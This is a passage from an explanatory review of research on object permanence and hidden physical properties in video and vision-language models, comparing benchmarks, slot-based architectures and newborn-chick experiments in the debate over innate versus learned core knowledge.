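| CPL | 80.5 | 75.3 | 68.3 |
| People | 90.6 | 88.0 | 80.0 |

ALOE, a general video-reasoning network, gained little from the reference clips that revealed the hidden properties. CPL, which Chen and colleagues built for this task, has a separate module that infers mass and charge from the objects' paths. It labeled mass correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a similar network without the reference clips. The clips therefore contained information about mass that ALOE made little use of.

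Matching a mass to the right object is easy in ComPhy, because every object in a set has a unique combination of colour, shape and material. The objects also appear in separate clips, so the test doesn't involve following them through occlusion.

*Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses a single video to reveal a property and then test a prediction that depends on it. In a typical mass test, a ball rolls into a red object, and the collision shows how easily the object moves. A curtain then covers the scene while the software rearranges it. When the curtain withdraws, something is about to hit the red object while a yellow one falls from above. The red object will be knocked clear if it is light but will stay in the way if it is heavy. The task is to predict whether the two objects will touch.

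The clips come in matched pairs that start with the same picture after the curtain but differ in the hidden property and the right answer. Tung and colleagues also tested models on clips without the opening part. A model that uses the hidden property should do worse on these shortened clips. The table gives accuracy in per cent, for full clips before the slash and shortened clips after it.

| Property | MCVD | SlotFormer | DPI-Net |
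|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 54.2 / 53.1 | 58.9 / 57.3 | 75.9 / 60.1 |
| Friction | 52.6 / 54.2 | 54.2 / 54.2 | 52.5 / 54.7 |
| Elasticity | 52.6 / 51.6 | 58.3 / 56.8 | 52.1 / 52.4 |
| Deformability | 57.8 / 58.3 | 55.2 / 56.3 | 60.2 / 62.6 |

MCVD predicts pixels, while SlotFormer first divides the picture into objects. Neither gained noticeably from the opening part. SlotFormer's gain of 1.6 points on mass amounts to three clips out of 192. DPI-Net, which receives exact 3D positions from the simulator, did gain on mass. Tung and colleagues think it may have learned to infer mass, but they also describe it as receiving the hidden properties as input, in which case it would not need to infer mass.

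People averaged only about 60% on Physion++. They did better than the video models on mass, friction and elasticity, but worse than most of them on deformability. Because the test is hard even for people, a low score on it is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a low score on ComPhy is.

### Vision-language models and the curtain

In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 384 of the Physion++ clips. GPT-5.5 got 58% right, Gemini-3-Flash 52% and Qwen3-VL 49%. On the 64 mass clips, they scored 61%, 53% and 42%, respectively.

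GPT-5.5 got both clips right in 7 of the 32 mass pairs (22%), less than the 25% expected from random answers. But it was right every time it gave different answers to the two clips in a pair. The right answers in a pair are always opposite, so a model that gives the same answer to both clips gets exactly one right. GPT-5.5 got 39 of the 64 clips right, 14 of them in those seven pairs. The remaining 25 must have come one from each of the other 25 pairs, so it gave the same answer to both clips in each of those pairs. If it had been guessing which answer went with which clip, it would have got all seven pairs right about once in 128 attempts.

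The same calculation for all three scenarios with a curtain, which test mass, friction and bounciness, gives these numbers of pairs.

| System | Different answers, right way round | Same answer to both | Different answers, wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 81 | 3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 18 | 76 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 | 71 | 25 |
| PhysMind | 35 | 69 | 8 |

Gemini-3-Flash shows no sign of using the hidden property. GPT-5.5 apparently uses it sometimes, although it gave the same answer to both clips in 72% of pairs. This doesn't prove that it remembered anything from before the curtain, because the objects move briefly after the curtain withdraws, and a sliding object reveals its friction again as it slows. Mass should stay hidden until the next collision, but the only evidence for mass is those seven pairs. Repeating the test without the opening part, as Tung and colleagues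 did, would help show whether GPT-5.5 relies on memory.

PhysMind uses Gemini-3-Flash to interpret the scene and the question. It builds a simulated copy of the scene, fits mass ratios, friction and bounciness to the observed paths, and then runs the simulation forward. Storing these properties explicitly probably explains much of its advantage over Gemini-3-Flash alone. PhysMind still relies partly on appearance, because it uses values from similar-looking objects when two objects haven't yet touched.

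### Heavy because it looks heavy

A model can often guess an object's mass from its appearance, without watching anything move. Adults also do this, expecting larger, darker and denser-looking objects to be heavier, according to *Perception of Size and Mass Relationships of Moving and Stationary Object*. The guess is useful to a robot about to lift a steel pan, but a model can't use appearance to tell a full box from an empty one.

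Vision-language models are unreliable even at estimating an object's mass from video. *PhysQuantAgent* (Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on videos of real objects with measured masses and found that adding visual prompts significantly improved their estimates.

The clearest comparison of appearance and motion as cues involves hidden properties other than mass. In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two videos showed the thicker liquid, the bouncier ball or the greater friction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.99 for real liquids but only about 0.6 for simulated ones. Zhan and colleagues think such models recognise the liquid instead of measuring how it spreads. On friction, V-JEPA 2, with a small network trained to read its features, scored 0.97 on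 simulated videos like those used in training but 0.48 on real ones. The score on real videos rose to 0.87 after training on some of them.

In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) trained a system to identify which of two real objects was heavier. It was right 85.6% of the time for objects it had not seen. Motion contributed 11.2 percentage points, so appearance alone would have given about 74%. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), a model makes different predictions when a ball moves into a paper cup than when it moves into a bag of rice. The difference may come from what the model has learned about cups and rice, rather than from an ability to infer mass from a collision.

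Video generators may not keep an object's properties constant even while it is visible. *Motion Without State* (2026) found that no single law of contact described the bounces of generated balls, and that the balls crossed 43 of 49 barriers that were too high for them. If a ball's bounciness changes from one visible bounce to the next, the generator has no stable value to preserve when the ball passes behind a screen.

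### Reading mass from features

Researchers use objects that look the same, or choose their appearance independently of their mass, so that models cannot infer mass from appearance. Kaszyński simulated collisions between two identical-looking spheres and trained a small network to compare mass ratio and bounciness across videos. The network was 88% accurate with features from V-JEPA 2 and 79% accurate with features from DINOv2, which processes each frame separately. V-JEPA 2's features therefore contain more information about the collision than DINOv2's, although the small network may be partly responsible for inferring mass.

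*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) added a later event to predict. Two clips show a puck striking an object at known speeds, and a third stops at the moment of contact. A simple regression uses features of all three clips to predict how far the object will then slide. The table shows the share of variation in log distance that the prediction explains, where 1 is perfect.

| Features | Fixed camera | Varied camera, light and clutter | Varied, with another object's first two clips |
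|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.470 |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 0.474 |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 0.476 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 0.477 |
| Untrained network | 0.977 | 0.476 | 0.476 |

With a fixed camera, even an untrained network does almost perfectly, because the pixels show the distance of each earlier slide. In the varied scenes, performance differs between models, and swapping the clips confirms that the predictions depend on the object's own history.

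However, the task doesn't require a separate estimate of mass. The object leaves at a speed proportional to the puck's, and the distance it slides grows with the square of that speed. If it slid 9 cm after a strike at 0.45 m/s, it should slide 16 cm after one at 0.6 m/s, regardless of its mass or the floor's roughness. Mehta and Baviskar also conclude that the regression relies on how far the object slid. Changing the floor or the weight of the puck for the third strike would make the test more demanding.

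They also show why finding mass in a model's features is weak evidence that a prediction uses it. A linear classifier could read mass from raw pixels almost perfectly. Erasing that information reduced prediction performance by only 0.001 with a fixed camera, but by 0.350 in the varied scenes.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in models trained on a robot finger pushing identical-looking objects. Extra training targets made mass easier to read from the models' features, but the predicted effect of a push depended on mass only a quarter as strongly as it should have. One model showed the reverse for drag, which was hard to read from the model's features even though its forecasts for gliding objects changed with drag at almost exactly the right rate.

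### Supplying the memory

A predictor can make better forecasts if researchers store hidden properties for it. In *IMPULSE*, Jin and Chou (2026) gave a simulated block three test pushes and used a physics formula to summarise its response in eight numbers. They passed these numbers to a small predictor trained on V-JEPA 2's features. The summary lowered the error of one-second forecasts by 11.6 to 12.8% on 512 new blocks, with improvements in all eight training runs. Raw measurements from the pushes worked about as well, so access to the earlier events mattered more than this particular summary.

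In both this experiment and CALIPER, the researchers' software decides which earlier clips belong to the object, so the models don't have to follow it through occlusion or remember its mass. V-JEPA 2's predictor would probably struggle to do this, because it lost hidden moving balls so quickly in the tests by Xie and Alanwar, and remembering a mass is of little use if the model has lost track of the object.

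A direct test could use two balls that look identical but differ in mass. The balls would collide, roll behind a screen, come out and collide again. A matched control would swap their masses, so the balls would look the same just before the second collision but the correct prediction for it would be different. There seem to be no published results from such a test for any video predictor or generator.

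## Must the idea of an object be built in, or can it be learned?

A machine can learn from video to keep track of hidden objects, but the most successful systems have a good deal built in, such as a separate memory for each object. Among animals, newborn chicks give the clearest evidence that some of this ability is inborn. Chicks that had never seen one object hide another still searched behind the right screen. Other chicks saw thousands of events in which a hidden object jumped to a different place, but this did not change where they looked.

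### The core-knowledge argument

Many developmental psychologists, Elizabeth Spelke among them, think that people begin life with a few expectations about objects, which they call core knowledge. Objects stay in one piece, move along connected paths and don't pop in and out of existence. The argument has three premises:

1. The expectations appear early. Infants show signs of them within about four months, long before they search for hidden toys.
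2. Young animals have had little experience from which to learn them. Some succeed the first time they see an object disappear behind another.
3. Distantly related species, such as humans and chickens, share them.

If all three are true, a common starting point seems a simpler explanation than separate learning by every animal.

Someone who favours learning can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. An infant of three and a half months who has been awake for eight hours a day has had about 850 hours to watch things move. Each time a hidden object comes back into view, the infant can check what it expected against what it sees. Every species lives among objects that persist, so good learners of any species should end up with the same expectation. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, point out that a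 fixed expectation and a learned one predict the same behaviour in any animal raised in a natural world. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the world in which the animal is raised.

They can't do that with infants, but they can with chicks, and they can choose exactly what a machine starts with.

### Permanence supplied by a physics engine

ADEPT has the most knowledge built in. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) takes the idea of an object as given and proposes that a system mainly needs to learn how to find objects in a picture. ADEPT works in four steps.

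1. One network divides the frame into objects, and another estimates each object's size, position, velocity and rotation. It allows only two shapes: a thin slab, usually for screens, and an ellipsoid for everything else.
2. The program keeps many complete guesses about the scene, called particles, and gives each one a weight.
3. A physics engine moves every guess forward in time, including the objects that nobody can see.
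4. The program compares the guesses with the next frame, raises the weight of those that fit, and replaces poor guesses with copies of good ones.

Surprise at each moment is −log p, where p is the probability, based on the program's earlier guesses, of what it now observes. Suppose 99% of the weight is on guesses that place a cube behind the screen. When the screen falls, the surprise is 0.01 if the cube is there and 4.6 if the floor is bare (using natural logarithms).

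An ordinary physics engine would assign almost no probability to a cube vanishing, so all of ADEPT's guesses would fit the bare floor about equally badly and the method would break down. Smith and colleagues therefore gave their engine a very low probability of deleting an object, creating one or changing its velocity. ADEPT needs these possibilities to recover after a physically impossible event.

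Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on eight scenarios based on infant experiments, including the drawbridge. It was the only model to do better than chance on all eight, and its success rates were similar to those of adults. ADEPT represents objects as rough shapes, which lets it handle unfamiliar objects but loses information about which object is which. Smith and colleagues compare this with young infants who overlook a change of shape, although Wilcox found that infants used shape to tell objects apart at four and a half months.

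ADEPT shows that a system with permanence built in can come close to human judgments on these scenes. Whether permanence had to be built in remains open, because the program was never set up to learn it.

### One code per object

PLATO (2022), which Piloto and colleagues built at DeepMind, represents objects separately but has no physics engine. One network compresses each object's visible pixels into a code of 16 numbers, for up to eight objects. A second network takes the codes from the current and all earlier frames, computes how the objects affect one another, and predicts each object's next code.

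To test whether separate codes matter, the researchers built a "flat" version with a single code of 128 numbers for the whole scene. It had as much room to describe each picture, and its predictor had about four million more adjustable weights. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the impossible videos got the higher surprise score. Guessing would give 50%.

| Concept | PLATO | Flat version |
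|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89 | 71 |
| Directional inertia | 73 | 69 |
| Solidity | 72 | 50 |
| Object persistence | 68 | 51 |
| Unchangeableness (such as keeping its shape) | 66 | 49 |

The flat version's results for inertia varied so much between training runs that even a score of 69% is not reliably above chance. PLATO also did well on videos made for ADEPT, without further training. It scored 97% on the longer drawbridge test.

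PLATO learned from little data. It averaged 75% when its predicting part was trained on 50,000 videos. Piloto and colleagues equate those videos to 28 hours of visual experience, but they equate the full set of 300,000 to 52 days. These estimates are inconsistent, because at the second rate 50,000 videos would last almost 9 days. Both 28 hours and 9 days are less than a young infant has seen.

The main objection is that PLATO received the answers to two hard problems. The simulator supplied the exact outline of every object in every frame and kept each object in the same place in PLATO's memory. When a ball came out from behind a screen, PLATO didn't have to match it to the ball that went in. The flat version encoded the whole picture in one code, so it lacked this help as well as the separate codes. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't show how much each contributed.

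Piloto and colleagues reply that PLATO showed no surprise effect before training, so the outlines and tracks can't explain its success on their own. They are right, but PLATO might still have failed without this information. They also mention that the flat version came much closer to PLATO in preliminary experiments where the training videos looked more like the tests. Separate codes may therefore help mainly when a system must apply what it has learned to new kinds of event. Hespos, who studied infants with Baillargeon and wrote an editorial on PLATO, told Scientific American that learning from experience goes far but has limits.

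### How slots find objects, and why they lose them

Slot attention removes the need for supplied outlines. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced it for still images. A slot is a list of numbers that can come to describe any one object, and a model has a fixed number of them. For each frame:

1. An image network turns the picture into a grid of features.
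2. The model gives every slot a score at every position for how well the two match.
3. At each position, a softmax turns the scores of all the slots into shares that add up to 1. If the ball's slot scores 3 at some position and the only other slot scores 1, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. One slot can gain only what others lose, so the slots compete.
4. Each slot takes a weighted average of the features across the picture. For this, the model rescales the slot's own shares so that they add up to 1.
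5. A small recurrent network mixes this average into the slot's old contents. Steps 2 to 5 repeat a few times.

In a video, the finished slots from one frame become the starting point for the next, usually after a predictor has adjusted them. Training needs no labels, because the model only has to rebuild the picture, or its features, from the slots.

Step 4 causes the trouble when an object is hidden. Suppose the ball's slot has shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 at three positions, which are rescaled to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. When a screen covers the ball, the shares drop to 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which are rescaled to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The slot's original shares are now close to zero everywhere, but the model still updates it at full strength, using features of the screen.

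Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, show the result with a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. The kayaker's slot drifts to the hull, and when the kayaker reappears, a different slot represents the kayaker. Training the model to reconstruct the image adds to the problem, because it rewards every slot for explaining something visible.

A learned predictor may do very little to prevent this. *SlotContrast* (2025) is a slot model trained to keep each slot similar from one frame to the next. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) replaced SlotContrast's predictor with a copy of the previous slots, and the model's score for grouping pixels into objects rose from 36.3 to 36.6. On those videos, the slots stayed consistent because each frame's slots started from those of the previous frame, which doesn't help once the object is out of sight.

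Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is a gate. If α is the gate's value, between 0 and 1, the slot becomes

new slot = α × (update from this frame) + (1 − α) × (old slot)

The same α reduces a hidden object's contribution to the reconstructed image. The gate has to close almost completely. If it stays 5% open and the updates contain no information about the ball, only 21% of the original contents remain after 30 frames, or about one second of video.

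### Imagining the hidden part of the path

Freezing a slot preserves the ball's appearance but leaves its position where it disappeared. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (Traub, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes Loci-Looped, a model that can also update the position. Each slot has one code for appearance and another for position. At every step, the model predicts both codes and uses gates to mix the predictions with what it extracts from the new frame. When the gates close completely, the model relies only on its own predictions, so it can keep moving a hidden ball along its predicted path.

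Traub and colleagues trained Loci-Looped on 1,000 simulated videos of objects crossing a scene at constant speed. In the test, objects passed behind a large screen and were hidden for a quarter of their time in the scene. Of the objects it had picked up, Loci-Looped tracked 96.6% until they left the scene. SAVi, an earlier slot model for video, tracked 3.2%, and a version of Loci-Looped without the inner loop tracked 7.4%.

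When an object did not come out from behind the screen, the model's prediction error rose. The rise was barely significant when the object was due to reappear, but clear when the screen fell and showed that it was gone. In between, the model tended to keep the object's predicted position behind the screen, although no object in its training videos had ever stayed there. This is close to the definition of object permanence used here, since the model continued to assign the object a definite location.

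Traub and colleagues' claim that the model learned this "from scratch" is slightly overstated, because the model received a picture of each scene's empty background and was penalized for opening its gates. The penalty trained it to rely on its predictions even when everything was visible. In shorter training runs with different penalties, the rate of successful tracking was 77% with the strongest penalty, 55% with one ten times weaker, and zero with one a hundred times weaker. The designers built in a preference for relying on the model's own predictions, though not the rule that hidden objects persist.

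### Slots compared with general video models

A newer system, *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026), does not use the background picture. It builds on SlotContrast and splits each slot into appearance and position. (*Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) similarly separates an object's lasting identity from its look in the current frame.) iSEE compares the share of the frame assigned to each slot with the largest share that slot has had before. When the share falls far enough, iSEE freezes the slot's appearance, and a component called the "walker" updates its position by following the movement of whatever is at the object's last position. The walker learns only from where objects reappear.

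The table shows how well several systems located a hidden target in still-camera videos from LA-CATER, the dataset used for OPNet. The score is the percentage of frames with the target hidden in which the predicted box overlapped the true box by at least a set threshold, averaged over several thresholds.

| System | Occluded | Contained | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, trained with boxes and identities | 73.8 | 86.7 | 81.0 |
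| iSEE | 80.5 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| iSEE's slot, left where the target vanished | 57.8 | 56.8 | 41.9 |
| Loci-Looped | 56.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| SlotContrast | 8.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

SlotContrast has a slot for each object and still did far worse than leaving a box where the target vanished, so having slots is not enough for object permanence. Loci-Looped also did much worse on this test than on its own, where nothing carried an object away.

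Paudel and colleagues separated recognition from permanence, as Meltzoff and Moore did for infants, by adding their components one at a time. Detecting the occlusion and freezing the slot raised the share of targets that returned to their own slot from 32% to 78%, but raised the score for locating hidden targets only from 7% to 20%. The walker, added last, raised the score for locating hidden targets from 30% to 81% and barely changed the share that returned to their own slot.

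iSEE is weaker outside these simple scenes. With a moving camera, its location scores fell to between 46% and 54%. On real driving video, it returned a car to its own slot after 48% of occlusions, compared with 29% for SlotContrast and 87% for the supervised RAM.

No published test seems to compare iSEE with a general video predictor. After occlusions of more than four seconds, iSEE returned 78% of LA-CATER targets to their slots, whereas V-JEPA 2 lost track of moving balls almost immediately in Xie and Alanwar's tests. But only iSEE had trained on scenes like those in its test. After similar training, V-JEPA 2 also kept track of a ball in a moving box, so the difference in training may explain the gap just as well as V-JEPA 2's lack of slots does. When researchers tested both kinds of model on Physion++, the slot-based SlotFormer had little advantage over a pixel predictor.

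### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

Newly hatched chicks can walk, and they become attached to the first moving object they see and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore control everything a chick has seen, then hide the object and see where the chick goes.

Wood and colleagues hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each one in a chamber whose walls displayed a virtual room. For four days, the room contained one moving object and nothing that could hide it. In the tests that followed, two screens rose from the floor, and the object either moved behind one of them or stayed still while a screen slid over to cover it and carried it back. The object remained hidden for two minutes.

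In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time at the correct screen when the object had moved by itself, and seven did when the screen had carried it. The preference was weak in the second minute. Each chick had more than 700 trials, so the individual results are unlikely to be due to chance.

The second experiment tried to teach some chicks that an object hidden behind one screen would come back from behind another. Four chicks grew up in a world where this always happened, with no path between the two screens. Another four grew up in a world where the object always came back from behind the screen it had gone behind. Both worlds were perfectly predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events. In the tests, where the screens never came down, all eight chicks went to the screen the object had gone behind, so the first group had not learned the simple rule of their world.

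Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. A more modest explanation of the second experiment is that chicks go to where they last saw the object, which requires no expectation about hidden movement. This explanation fits the first experiment less well, because the sliding screen carried the object away from that place. However, the chicks might have followed the screen because it was the last thing to move.

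The experiments also don't rule out two kinds of learning. The first chicks had never seen an object hidden, but they had watched one move smoothly for four days. This experience matters, because chicks raised with objects that visibly jump about develop impaired object permanence. An expectation present at hatching may also come from a kind of training before birth, when waves of activity cross the retina as compact patches that move along connected paths, much as objects do. In simulations, networks that combine such waves with a rule that strengthens connections according to the timing of signals develop useful visual habits before they receive any images. Wood and colleagues suggest that an early critical period might then fix the result in place.

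### Video from a child's head

Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on video closer to a child's experience. The dataset, SAYCam, contains 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. V-JEPA did no better than guessing on IntPhys 2. A VideoMAE model trained on the same recordings scored 53%, about the same as V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than a million hours of other video.

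Su and colleagues take this as a sign that visual data alone may not be enough. The test can't establish that, because models with every kind of training did about equally badly. If better training video had helped a little, a test this hard might not have shown it. On the easier IntPhys, V-JEPA scored well above chance after training on even fewer hours of ordinary online video.

SAYCam is also a limited substitute for a child's experience. Its recordings amount to 59 days at eight waking hours a day. They start at 6 months, after infants in looking experiments have already shown signs of object permanence, so they miss the period that the core-knowledge argument is about. The model also learns only from watching, while a child turns its head, reaches and drops things, and can connect those actions with what happens next, as Su and colleagues point out.

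There seems to be no published study of whether such a model picks up expectations in the same order as infants. Researchers would have to save the model at many points in training and test each copy. At the end of training, PLATO did better on inertia than on persistence, whereas infants seem to expect a hidden object to exist before they expect it to keep moving in the same direction. This only hints at a different order, because the model didn't necessarily learn its highest-scoring concepts first, and Piloto and colleagues didn't study the order of learning.

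### Which premises do the machine results affect?

Machine results can't show when infants first expect objects to persist, but they do weaken the inference that an expectation present early in infancy appeared too early to have been learned. PLATO and V-JEPA both learned some of these expectations from fewer hours of video than a three-month-old has spent looking at the world. This evidence is limited because PLATO was given video with the objects already marked out, and V-JEPA went through the same videos many times.

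According to the second premise, young animals have had little *relevant* experience, and the machines help to show what might be relevant. iSEE's walker learned about hidden movement from moments when objects reappeared. The chicks in the first experiment had no such moments, so they can't have learned that way. They might have extended what they knew about visible movement. Researchers could test that idea by training a network only on objects in full view and then hiding one.

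The third premise is about animals, and agreement between engineered networks would not be evidence for or against common ancestry. At most, it would support the reply that any good learner ends up with the same expectation.

When a network learns permanence, it shows that learning can be enough for a network with that structure and training. It doesn't show how infants acquire permanence, and Piloto and colleagues say they did not intend PLATO as a direct model of how children do. The results with chicks suggest that the two processes may be quite different. V-JEPA 2's predictions about hidden balls changed after a few thousand training steps, while the chicks' choices did not change after thousands of contrary events.

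A closer comparison would give networks the same visual experience as the chicks. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) compares networks with newborn chicks, but the chick research it builds on is mainly about recognising visible objects. To test hidden objects, researchers could train a video predictor in the world where the object always returns from behind the wrong screen. An ordinary predictor should learn to expect the object there, because that would reduce its error. If it did, it would learn that world better than the chicks did, and so would be a poor model of how they come to expect objects to last.
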